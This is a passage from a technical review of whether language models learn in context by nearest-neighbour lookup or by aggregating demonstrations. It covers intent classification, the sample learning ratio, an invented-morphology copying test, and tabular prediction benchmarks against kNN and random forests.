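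| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 81.5 → 88.4 | 79.8 → 86.9 | 91.9 → 95.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 20 demonstrations | 86.4 → 89.5 | 87.6 → 87.8 | 94.1 → 95.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, 20 demonstrations | 87.6 → 90.6 | 88.2 → 89.8 | 96.4 → 97.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, full window | 89.0 → 92.1 | 90.6 → 91.7 | 97.6 → 98.2 |

Both LLaMA-2 models beat the nearest-neighbour baseline on every dataset. LLaMA-2-70B is also more accurate on every dataset than DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Milios and colleagues trained on the whole pool. The comparison covers only k = 1, so a better-tuned vote might do somewhat better. Most of the comparison also uses a single choice of examples for each pool.

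The model's lead over the nearest neighbour is largest with the small pool. For LLaMA-2-70B with a full window, doubling the pool cuts the lead from 10.6 to 6.7 points on Banking-77 and from 20.7 to 16.3 on HWU64. The nearest neighbour gains more percentage points, but it also starts with more errors. Doubling the pool removes 32% of the nearest neighbour's errors on Banking-77 and 13% on Clinic-150, compared with 29% and 25% of LLaMA-2-70B's. These pool-size results do not clearly show that the model learns faster or more slowly than lookup.

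With the pool fixed, retrieving enough demonstrations to fill the window instead of stopping at 20 also raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy, by one to two and a half points in every case. The added demonstrations helped even though they are less similar to the query than the first 20. They might have clarified the boundaries between intents, or they might have included the right label when the first 20 missed it. LLaMA-2-7B mostly gained little or nothing from a full window.

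### A better measure of similarity

A test by Milios and colleagues helps to distinguish lookup with a better similarity measure from other explanations. They trained the retriever on the 10 labelled examples per class, so that texts with the same intent got closer embeddings. The nearest-neighbour baseline then improved by 2.0 points on Banking-77, 7.6 on HWU64 and 6.6 on Clinic-150.

With this retriever, LLaMA 65B's lead over the nearest neighbour fell from 5.3 to 1.5 points on Banking-77, from 14.6 to 7.1 on HWU64 and from 9.6 to 4.1 on Clinic-150. Part of the change on Banking-77 came from a drop in LLaMA 65B's accuracy. LLaMA 7B no longer had a lead on Banking-77, where it and the nearest neighbour both scored 87.4%.

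More than half of the larger model's original lead may therefore have come from a better measure of which texts are alike. This doesn't rule out aggregation, because the retriever learned its new measure of similarity from the labels of all the examples together. A language model could similarly learn from the demonstrations in its prompt which differences matter. Or it could already have learned in pretraining that "my card hasn't come" and "where is my card" are the same request.

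The choice of retriever affected the language models less than it affected the nearest-neighbour baseline. Training the retriever raised or lowered LLaMA 65B's accuracy by less than two points. With LLaMA-2-7B, Sentence-BERT did better than the word-based BM25 search by 4.6 points on Banking-77 and 3.1 on HWU64.

### Similarity, label names and correct labels

Milios and colleagues changed one part of the demonstrations at a time to find out which parts the models use. They did this on HWU64 and on GoEmotions, a set of short comments labelled with more than 25 emotions.

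In one test, they kept the retrieved labels but replaced each text with another from the same class. This lowered accuracy on HWU64 for both OPT 175B and LLaMA 7B. The change would not affect a simple count of the labels, or a model that treated the labels as a shortlist and chose from it by their names, so the models must also have been using the similarity between the texts. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues had found much less reliance on similarity in their image experiment, where pairing the retrieved labels with random images lowered IDEFICS's score by only a few points. A similarity-weighted vote would also lose accuracy when the texts were replaced, so the HWU64 result is compatible with lookup.

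Another test replaced the label names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. This change would not affect nearest-neighbour accuracy, but all the models did worse. On HWU64, their learning curves kept roughly the same shape but started lower. Apparently the names raised the level of the curves, while most of the slope came from the demonstrations. The pool was fixed in this test, so the slope measures the benefit of a longer prompt. That benefit could come from aggregation or from a wider search among the retrieved examples.

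Finally, they shuffled the labels among the retrieved texts. This reduced accuracy most on HWU64, and more with longer prompts. The models still scored well above chance, probably because the correct label was often still in the prompt and they could identify it from its name. The larger models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. They seem to have followed the wrong pairings more closely, which suggests that they also rely more on the demonstrations when the labels are correct.

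On GoEmotions, by contrast, replacing the retrieved texts with others from the same class made almost no difference, but hiding the label names greatly reduced performance. Sentence-BERT's nearest neighbour also did very poorly. With 10 examples per class and no "neutral" class, its macro F1 (the average F1 over all classes) was 11.0, compared with 37.8 for LLaMA-2-70B and 32.3 for DeBERTa. As on SST-2, Sentence-BERT seems to match texts by subject more than by feeling. LLaMA-2-70B's large lead probably comes mainly from having learned what words like "remorse" mean.

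Similarity search also works poorly for the "neutral" class. Neutral was among the three most-retrieved classes for only 9% of the neutral test comments. Neutral comments have no content in common, so a neutral comment about football is likely to be closest to other comments about football, whatever emotion they express. Milios and colleagues removed all neutral examples from the pool without a clear loss in performance for LLaMA-2-70B.

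### Selection in longer prompts

Choosing demonstrations similar to the query may matter less when the prompt is longer and the model is stronger. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tests this by comparing random demonstrations with ones chosen for similarity to the query, for variety or for difficulty. It uses 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. The models are Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window of two million tokens, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with one million, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 128,000.

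In the main comparison, which used 64 demonstrations, the method of selecting them made little difference. Selecting by similarity significantly improved on random selection in 5 of 54 combinations of model and dataset, and selecting for variety did so in 7. Chance alone would produce about three such results. The evidence for no difference is weaker for translation and summarisation, because with only three runs per condition a moderate gain could easily go undetected.

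Example selection mattered more in classification, which is the most relevant task type for a nearest-neighbour comparison. Selecting examples for similarity helped significantly in 3 of 15 cases, and selecting for variety helped significantly in 6. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best selection method raised accuracy on Banking-77 only from 87.8% to 88.6%. On DialogRE, where the task is to identify the relation between people or things in a conversation, it raised the score from 66.1% to 70.9%.

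At this prompt size, a nearest-neighbour vote would depend far more on how the demonstrations are selected. On Banking-77, 64 random demonstrations would include only about 57% of the 77 classes, which would limit the vote's accuracy to about 57% if the classes were equally common. Retrieval from the full training set would mostly remove that limit. A model that does about as well with random demonstrations as with retrieved ones must be using something other than the labels of similar examples. This is most likely knowledge from pretraining, though aggregation is also possible.

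When the experimenters increased the number of demonstrations, similarity-based selection was clearly ahead in short prompts, but the gap closed as the prompts grew. Because the horizontal axis is prompt size, some of this convergence is unavoidable, as it was in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments. The retriever has less extra data to draw on as the prompt approaches the size of the pool.

Retrieval helped more in those earlier experiments, and the paper attributes this to their models' smaller context windows. That can't be the full explanation, because 64 demonstrations from Banking-77 would fit even in the original Llama-2's 4,000-token window. A simpler possibility is that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 were already better at these tasks and so gained less from close matches.

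Another proposed explanation is coverage. On almost all tasks, the embeddings of 64 demonstrations enclosed a region with over 80% of the volume enclosed by the full dataset. But this measures how widely the demonstrations are spread, not how close the nearest one is to a query. Examples at 0 and 1 enclose the whole line between them, yet a query at 0.5 is as far as it can be from its nearest example. If coverage does explain the result, the models must be interpolating between distant examples, which would be closer to aggregation than to lookup.

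In one of two further tests in the paper, the experimenters gave some demonstrations wrong answers taken from other demonstrations. Performance fell little as long as fewer than a quarter were wrong. A classifier that copied the single nearest label would lose about a fifth of its accuracy with a fifth of the labels wrong, so the models were doing something else. They may have combined several demonstrations, as a vote among several neighbours does, or relied on prior knowledge. Wrong answers did more harm to translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe, which the models probably knew less well.

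In the other test, the experimenters put every example from a dataset in the prompt, then repeated the examples to make it longer. Repetition adds no information, and a nearest-neighbour vote would give the same result if every example were repeated equally often and k grew in proportion. But the models' performance generally began to fall once the prompt filled more than a quarter of the context window. A learning curve that flattens or drops at very large prompt sizes may therefore reflect the model's trouble with long text, even if the added examples are still informative.

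### Combining similar and fixed demonstrations

Later methods try to combine the benefits of close matches and long prompts. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a prompt with a few demonstrations similar to the query and many more chosen at random. The random demonstrations stay the same for every query, so the model can process them once and reuse the result. The paper reports that random demonstrations are nearly as effective as similar ones in long prompts. The model could be looking up the few close matches and ignoring the rest, or it could be inferring a general boundary from the random set and using the close matches to refine it. Removing each group in turn would show which one the accuracy depends on.

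Some fixed sets may also be better than others. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* chooses one set of demonstrations whose average gradient (the direction in which training on them would change a model's weights) is close to the average for the full training set. The paper reports improvements over random selection for larger models in the same family and for several closed models, which qualifies the finding that selection hardly matters in long prompts.

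The same set serves every query, so none of these demonstrations is chosen for its similarity to a particular query. If the model were combining its demonstrations into a general picture of the task, we would expect the selected set to improve on a random one. But a representative set could also help a model that copies labels from similar demonstrations, by including more of the classes and leaving fewer queries without a close match. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by running a nearest-neighbour vote on both the selected and the random sets and checking whether it improves as much as the model does.

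## Removing or contradicting the most similar demonstrations

A nearest-neighbour vote depends entirely on the demonstrations most similar to the query. If a language model works the same way, removing those demonstrations should lower its accuracy, while removing dissimilar ones should make no difference. Researchers can test this by editing the prompt, without running a separate classifier for comparison. A related test keeps the most similar demonstration but makes it misleading, so that copying it and following the task's rule give different answers. In both kinds of test, reliance on similar demonstrations varies greatly across tasks and models.

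### The sample learning ratio

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, built prompts of seven lengths, doubling from 1,000 tokens to 64,000. At each length they tested the model without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query, and again without the 10% least similar. BM25 measured similarity by shared words. The sample learning ratio (SLR) compares the two scores:

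SLR = (1/7) Σ (score without the least similar 10%) / (score without the most similar 10%), summed over the seven lengths

A ratio of 1 means both removals have the same effect, and a ratio above 1 means removing the similar demonstrations does more harm. The model's attention works as usual throughout, which avoids a problem with the attention masks that Bertsch and colleagues used.

Here is a calculation with invented scores.

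| Prompt length in tokens | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the least similar 10% | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Without the most similar 10% | 25 | 32 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 68 | 72 |
| Ratio | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

The seven ratios average 1.31. Short prompts contribute most to this result because their scores are low, so the same difference in points gives a larger ratio. A gap of 15 points gives 1.60 when the scores are 40 and 25, but 1.20 when they are 90 and 75. A task that the model already does well therefore tends to have a ratio closer to 1, even if its score drops by as many points.

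### Results by task

The table summarises the ratios that Zou and colleagues measured for six models. It also gives a rough count of the demonstrations in the shortest prompts, calculated from the number that fit into 128,000 tokens. The last column is from a further test, described below, that compares new demonstrations with repeated ones.

| Task | Demonstrations in 1k tokens | Sample learning ratio | Do new demonstrations beat repeats? |
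|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic-150, intents | 57 | High | Not tested |
| TREC-fine, question types | 49 | High | Not tested |
| Banking-77, intents | 42 | High | Not tested |
| Naming a shape from its drawing code | 3 to 21 | High | Not tested |
| DialogRE, relations in a conversation | 3 | Moderate | Not tested |
| Mathematics with worked solutions | 2 to 6 | Close to 1 | Yes |
| Summarising news | 2 | Close to 1 | Yes |
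| Closing brackets in the right order | 3 to 21 | Close to 1 | Yes |
| Identifying a translation error | 3 to 21 | Close to 1 | Yes |
| GPQA, hard science questions, with explanations | 2 or 3 | Close to 1 | Yes |
| ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 16 to 18 | Close to 1 | No |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 3 to 21 | Close to 1 | No |

The tasks with high ratios are all in effect classification tasks, including the shape task, in which the model chooses from a list of shapes. Zou and colleagues used the results to divide their benchmark, ManyICLBench, into 5 "similar-sample" tasks and 11 "all-sample" tasks. They left out translation because models differ in how well they know the languages, and GoEmotions because its labels are subjective. The first five rows are the similar-sample tasks. The mathematics row covers five of the all-sample tasks, and each of the other rows covers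 one.

They interpret the similar-sample tasks as mainly requiring a model to find relevant demonstrations, and the all-sample tasks as requiring it to understand the whole set. If they are right, the ratio would separate lookup from aggregation. But neither a high ratio nor a ratio near 1 is enough to show which one a model is doing.

### A high ratio

On a task with many classes, removing the most similar demonstrations can remove the right label from the prompt. A 1,000-token prompt for Banking-77 has about 42 demonstrations for 77 classes, so removing the four most similar may remove the only one with the right label. Longer prompts have a similar problem. At 64,000 tokens there are about 2,700 demonstrations, or 35 per class, and the experiment removes the 270 most similar, which could include nearly every example of the right class. That would hurt almost any method of learning from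 the prompt.

Zou and colleagues therefore ran a control with Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 models. They replaced the most similar demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, and compared the score with the original prompt's score. Classification tasks still had higher ratios than the others, though accuracy dropped less than when they removed the demonstrations. The pattern held when they measured similarity with Sentence-BERT on a selection of tasks. So missing labels explain part of the original result, but the models also seem to use the similarity of the texts.

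This shows that the models rely on demonstrations near the query, but a method that aggregates demonstrations can also rely on the nearby ones. Suppose each text is a point on a line, with class A examples at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and class B examples at −2, −1 and 0. The class averages are 3 and −1, so a classifier that chooses the closer average correctly puts a query at 1.2 in class A. Removing the two nearest examples, at 1 and 2, moves the class A average to 4, and the classifier wrongly chooses B. Replacing them with more distant class A examples, at 6 and 7, moves the average to 5 and causes the same error.

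This classifier uses every example, yet it would have a high ratio and would also fail the control. So a high ratio is consistent with kNN but doesn't show that a model is equivalent to it. Calculating the ratio for a nearest-neighbour vote and a class-average classifier on the same prompts would give two reference values to compare with the model's ratio.

### A ratio near 1

A model that ignores its demonstrations has a ratio of 1, because removing any of them has no effect. On ARC-Challenge, each model's accuracy was about the same at every prompt length, so the models probably answered from prior knowledge. Accuracy on word sorting also barely changed with prompt length. Both are officially all-sample tasks, but there is no sign that the models learned much from the samples.

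Zou and colleagues checked for this with Llama-3.1-70B. They lengthened a 1,000-token prompt either with new demonstrations or by repeating the ones it already had, and calculated

1 − (score with repeats) / (score with new demonstrations)

They averaged the result over six lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens and called it the global context index. The index was close to zero for ARC-Challenge and word sorting, so they excluded both from a stricter list of nine "strong" all-sample tasks. On those nine, new demonstrations did better than repeats. Repeats show the expected format equally well, so learning the format can't easily explain the difference. But part of the difference may come from repetition hurting performance, as it did in an earlier experiment with very long prompts.

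The best evidence of aggregation in these experiments is a ratio near 1 together with a benefit from new demonstrations, but the benefit is small. The next table shows how average scores change between prompts of 1,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Five similar-sample tasks | Nine strong all-sample tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 → 76.6 | 45.5 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 → 76.5 | 47.4 → 48.6 |
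| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.4 → 74.2 | 58.3 → 65.1 |
| Mistral Large | 49.2 → 79.5 | 57.1 → 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 30.3 → 57.3 | 29.9 → 26.3 |

Almost all the improvement is on tasks where similar demonstrations matter. On the strong all-sample tasks, a prompt 32 times as long adds about four points for Llama-3.1-70B, and two of the five models get worse. If adding that many demonstrations makes so little difference, removing any tenth of them is unlikely to matter much. The ratio would then be close to 1 whether or not the model was aggregating.

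Prompt length also biases the ratio. A 4,000-token prompt holds only about seven news articles with their summaries. A tenth of seven is less than one demonstration, so unless the experimenters rounded up, the two versions of the prompt were identical and the ratio was exactly 1. The same would apply to summarisation at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and to most of the mathematics tasks at the shortest lengths. The tasks with the longest demonstrations are mainly all-sample tasks, so this would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

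Ranking by BM25 may also remove the wrong demonstrations. Two algebra problems can have the same solution method but few words in common. If a model looked up problems with the same method, removing those with similar wording would leave most of its useful demonstrations in place, so its ratio would be near 1 even though it relied on lookup.

### A prompt where copying gives the wrong answer

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by making the two strategies produce different answers. Their prompts describe a small invented language in which endings express meanings. The following example is shortened. A full prompt has two demonstrations of each kind, in random order, and every prompt uses a new assignment of endings to meanings.

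| Meaning and word | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The rule gives "wug-or-nak", with "-or" for "big" and "-nak" for "many". A model that reuses the endings of "big one zud" gives "wug-or-um". No demonstration has the endings "-or-nak", so a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies a complete pair of endings can't get the right answer.

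The main measure compares the probabilities of these two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

Yang and colleagues also measured how often the correct form was the most probable of all four combinations of endings (guessing would give 25%) and how often the model wrote the correct form without being given options. The table shows 9 of the 17 models they tested.

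| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Model writes the correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.73 | 12% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Six of the 17 models clearly favoured the copied answer, with P(copy) of at least 0.70. Five of those six are Pythia models from 2023. Eight models clearly favoured the correct answer, and three were in between. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 12B copies while Qwen3 1.7B mostly follows the rule. None of the models has more than 13 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results how often much larger current models copy.

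Yang and colleagues also removed the closest example, so their experiment is directly comparable with the removal test above. For Pythia 2.8B, the copied answer was typically about seven times as probable as the correct one before the removal, while the correct answer was about four times as probable as the copied one afterwards. Removing two unrelated lines made almost no difference. For Qwen3 8B, the correct answer was thousands of times as probable as the copied one both before and after the removal. Removing the closest example helps a model that copies here because the example is designed to mislead, whereas removing similar demonstrations does harm in classification because they usually have the right label.

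The diagnostic is better at ruling out copying than at ruling out kNN. Writing "wug-or-nak" requires information from at least two demonstrations, which is a minimal form of aggregation. But the prompt states the meaning of each ending directly, so the model could look up "big" and "many" separately and combine the results. A separate vote on each ending would also succeed, because of the demonstrations in the table that share a word with "big many" and have a second ending, two have "-nak" and one has "-um". A model that produces its answer piece by piece could therefore work like a nearest-neighbour vote at each step and still pass.

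The model may be copying by continuing repeated text rather than by looking up demonstrations similar to the query. After writing "wug-or-", for example, it may add whichever ending most recently followed "-or-". To test this, Yang and colleagues disrupted the 16 attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in Pythia 2.8B that were most specialised in continuing repeated text. When given the preceding endings, the model then chose the right next ending in 49% of cases, up from 18%. When it had to write the whole form itself, it was correct only 11% of the time, up from 5%. Repeating earlier text seems to be part of why the model gets the answer wrong, but stopping it doesn't give the model the ability to combine endings.

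### Copying during pretraining

Some developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Yang and colleagues used these to find out when models stop copying. At each checkpoint, they blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt while it answered, and measured how much this changed the balance between the two answers. In the example above, they blocked attention to either the misleading "-um" in "zud-or-um" or the word "many" in the query.

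The table shows when OLMo-2 7B passed various thresholds. Except for the change in attention, each date is the point where a fitted curve crosses the threshold.

| Stage | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Begins the answer with the right word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the first attribute alone | 76 billion |
| Writes combinations that the prompt demonstrates | 224 billion |
| Gives the right ending for the second attribute alone | 338 billion |
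| The query word affects the answer more than the misleading ending | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing combination on 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

The model could reproduce individual endings and demonstrated combinations long before it could reliably produce a new combination. By 630 billion tokens, its answers depended more on the query than on the misleading ending, but it still did worse than chance at ranking the missing combination first. An accuracy curve alone wouldn't show this change in what its answers depended on.

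The timing depends heavily on the format, though. In a version with short codes instead of invented words, OLMo-2 7B exceeded chance after only about 143 billion tokens, and its attention changed at about the same time. The model may have needed the extra training partly to cope with invented words and their endings.

Seven of the 17 training runs that Yang and colleagues followed ended above chance. In the other ten, the query word never gained a lasting advantage over the misleading ending. Pythia's training stopped at about 300 billion tokens, and at that stage OLMo-2 7B couldn't do the task with invented words either. But OLMoE, from the same developers as OLMo-2, was still below chance after 5 trillion tokens, so more training isn't always enough.

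### Training models to combine definitions

Yang and colleagues then tried to teach models to follow the rule. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on a billion tokens of ordinary text, with or without 3% synthetic documents similar to the test. These documents defined endings, asked for combinations of them and gave the answers, using different words and endings from the test. With the synthetic documents, P(copy) fell to 0.006 and the model wrote the correct form on 99.4% of prompts. With ordinary text alone, P(copy) stayed near 0.84 and the model was correct on 1.3%. Adding real passages that define a term and later use it, but ask no questions about it, made no difference.

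In a smaller experiment, SmolLM2-360M was trained on synthetic documents in which every combination asked for already appeared on another word in the same document. The model could therefore have learned to find a matching demonstration and copy its endings. When test prompts had no demonstration of the requested combination, the model still produced it on 65% and 77% of them in two runs. Training on documents that left one combination out raised this to 71% and 84%. A model can apparently learn to combine definitions even when lookup would be enough for its training examples.

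Discouraging copying was much less effective. Yang and colleagues penalised the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer whenever they attended to the misleading ending. This attention almost disappeared, but the model never wrote the correct form. Removing the closest example also weakened the wrong answer without, by itself, producing the right one.

The skill also didn't transfer to other tasks. SmolLM2-1.7B's scores changed by no more than three percentage points on any of the five tests of combining information outside this format. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question about it. This improved accuracy on text classification with made-up labels by 17.6 points on TREC and 17.2 on DBpedia compared with fine-tuning on the original documents, but it had no effect on copying in the invented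 language. Nearest-neighbour lookup can solve a classification task with made-up labels, so better accuracy there doesn't imply that a model can follow a rule when the closest demonstration contradicts it.

### Fine-tuning with similar demonstrations

The demonstrations used in training can also affect how much a model copies. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four models on prompts with up to five demonstrations. The tasks were translating from English, writing database queries, and converting requests in several languages into a formal notation. One version of the training used random demonstrations, and another used those most similar to each input.

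To track how well the models used similar demonstrations, they put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt, together with the correct answer, among otherwise random demonstrations. They then calculated

ICL-score = Σⱼ wⱼ · sim(ŷ, yⱼ), where wⱼ = K(x, xⱼ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

and averaged it over the queries. K measures how similar the query x is to a demonstration's input, and sim measures how similar the model's output ŷ is to the demonstration's answer. The weights have the same form as those in a similarity-weighted vote. If the answers were class labels, and sim were 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, the score would be the share of the vote won by the model's answer.

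Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, two other demonstrations have similarities of 0.2 and 0.1, and any two different answers have a similarity of 0.3. A model that reproduces the paraphrase's answer scores (0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 1.2, or about 0.83. A model that reproduces the answer from the demonstration with similarity 0.2 scores about 0.42.

A model therefore scores high when it behaves like a nearest-neighbour method, and the measure can't identify aggregation. It also can't fully separate lookup from prior knowledge, because a model that translates the query correctly without using the prompt will give an answer close to the paraphrase's.

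A second measure is for blind copying, where the model repeats an answer from the prompt regardless of whether its input resembles the query. Malu and colleagues shuffled the answers so that every input had a wrong one, and measured how closely the output matched any answer except the one now attached to the paraphrase. A nearest-neighbour classifier would return the paraphrase's new, wrong answer, so it wouldn't count as a blind copier. Prior knowledge complicates this measure too, because the correct answer is still in the prompt, attached to another input, and a model that translates well on its own will partly match it.

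Models had higher blind-copying scores after training with similar demonstrations than after training with random ones. The effect was mild and not always present on real data, and Malu and colleagues describe the shuffled prompts as a stress test rather than a measure of normal use. Their explanation is that when every demonstration in training is relevant, the model doesn't need to learn to tell relevant from irrelevant ones. If that's right, this training makes a model less like kNN in one respect, since kNN uses similarity to choose labels.

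Training with random demonstrations had the opposite drawback, making the models almost insensitive to how similar the demonstrations were. Their ICL-score fell steadily during training. When a close match was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Random demonstrations rarely help with a particular input, so a model can learn to ignore them during training.

Malu and colleagues found that training on a mixture of demonstrations worked better than training on only random or only similar ones. They gave some inputs random demonstrations, others similar ones, and the rest one similar demonstration among random ones. They also added some paraphrases of the inputs. The resulting models made good use of close matches, stayed competitive when there were none, and showed less blind copying than models trained only on similar demonstrations.

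## Tables of numbers: language models, kNN and random forests

On text, a language model can beat kNN because its training has already given it information about what praise or a card payment is. Tables of numbers are a cleaner test of learning from examples. If the experimenter removes the column names and replaces the classes with numbers, the prompt doesn't show whether a column contains ages or bean sizes, so the model has little prior knowledge to use. It has to learn from the rows in its prompt, which kNN can also use. In these tests, general-purpose language models mostly learn less than kNN does. A language model with extra training on synthetic tables usually does better than the kNN baseline in the same paper, but that baseline seems weaker than it should be.

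### Random forests as a second baseline

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single columns, such as "is column 4 above 620?", and assigns the query the most common class among the training rows with the same results. The program builds each tree from a different random sample of the rows, choosing tests that separate the classes as cleanly as possible. The forest predicts the class that the most trees predict.

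A random forest aggregates the labels of many rows to choose which columns to split on and at what values. kNN weights every column equally, whatever the labels. Where a forest does much better than kNN, the rows contain information that a nearest-neighbour vote misses, so a language model could gain by doing more than lookup. Logistic regression played a similar role in the text experiments.

Removing the names doesn't completely rule out prior knowledge, because pretraining data may include well-known tables with their labels. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 for such knowledge. They removed every row of one class from the training data, then asked for the classes of those rows. A method that learns only from the remaining rows can't predict the missing class, and all eight conventional classifiers scored zero.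 Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two datasets, iris and breast cancer, and to a large extent on two others.

### Training on synthetic tables

*MachineLearningLM*, from September 2025, describes an attempt to teach a language model to learn from tables. Its starting point was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The training data came from about three million synthetic causal models, which are networks of variables in which each variable v depends on some of the others, its parents, plus random noise:

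x_v = f_v(parents of v) + noise

The functions f_v varied widely, and about 30% were small sets of decision trees. Each network produced one table with 5 to 50 columns. To create between 2 and 10 classes, the program cut the range of one variable at random points and numbered the intervals in random order. A prompt contained 50 queries and up to 1,024 labelled rows, or fewer if that many did not fit into 32,000 tokens.

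Every table has a new rule and arbitrary class numbers, so memorising rules doesn't help. Training favours whatever procedure predicts best across many tables. Lookup would help somewhat, but a procedure that also worked out which columns matter should predict better. This is a reason to expect aggregation, but it doesn't prove that the model learned it.

For roughly the first million tables, the researchers also used a random forest as a filter. They fitted it to the labelled rows, skipped tables on which it did no better than guessing, and kept only the queries it answered correctly. This removed queries with unpredictable answers, which can destabilise early training. The filter also favoured queries that a forest can answer, including some that kNN would get wrong. For the remaining two million or so tables, they stopped filtering queries but still skipped uninformative tables.

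The prompts contain integers instead of decimals. The program first standardises each column, which means subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation to get z. It then calculates

i = 120z + 500, rounded and limited to the range 0 to 999

A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 620. Shorter numbers leave room for more rows, and the model no longer has to compare decimals such as 1.11 and 1.9, which language models sometimes get wrong. The researchers ran each prompt with the demonstrations in five random orders and added up the probabilities, which reduces the effect of order.

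### Average accuracy on 31 datasets

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on the 31 datasets in the main evaluation, with demonstrations drawn at random. TabICL is a network trained only on tables. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini are general-purpose OpenAI models.

| Demonstrations in total | kNN | Random forest | TabICL | GPT-5-mini | o3-mini | Qwen, untrained on tables | Qwen, trained on tables |
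|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| 32 | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 59.0 | 55.6 | 66.7 |
| 128 | 68.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| 512 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 |

The paper concludes that the trained model clearly surpasses kNN. The model's average lead is 3.1 points with 8 demonstrations and 4.2 with 512. Over that range, the trained model gains 16.9 points, kNN 15.8 and the forest 18.6. The trained model therefore improves only slightly faster than kNN, while the forest extends its lead over kNN.

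The results for individual datasets are less one-sided. With 8 demonstrations, the trained model beats kNN on at least 17 of the 31 datasets. With either 64 or 512 demonstrations, it beats kNN on 24. At 512, it loses on six and ties on one. In an extended evaluation on 86 further datasets, kNN beats the trained model on more than a quarter with 512 demonstrations.

With 512 demonstrations, two datasets account for more than half of the trained model's average lead over kNN. The model leads by 37 points on ringnorm, an artificial dataset, and by 35 on a dataset for locating people indoors from Bluetooth signals. Its average lead on the other 29 datasets is about two points.

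### Three learning curves

The next table gives accuracy on ringnorm and on two datasets from the extended evaluation. The firewall data lists network connections and the action a firewall took on each. MAGIC contains telescope recordings of gamma rays and of background particles that look similar.

| Dataset and method | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm, kNN | 53.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
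| Ringnorm, random forest | 69.1 | 79.6 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| Ringnorm, untrained Qwen | 64.7 | 69.2 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| Ringnorm, trained Qwen | 89.9 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Firewall, kNN | 81.2 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| Firewall, random forest | 84.6 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| Firewall, untrained Qwen | 60.4 | 62.8 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
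| Firewall, trained Qwen | 78.6 | 79.9 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| MAGIC, kNN | 64.5 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MAGIC, random forest | 64.9 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| MAGIC, untrained Qwen | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| MAGIC, trained Qwen | 68.6 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 79.0 | 66.4 |

Ringnorm shows most clearly that the trained model can do something kNN can't. The data has 20 columns and two classes. In the wide class, every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. In the tight class, the standard deviation is 1, and the centre lies a distance of 2 from the centre of the wide class. The average squared distance between two random rows is then

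- wide and wide: 20 × (4 + 4) = 160
- wide and tight: 20 × (4 + 1) + 4 = 104
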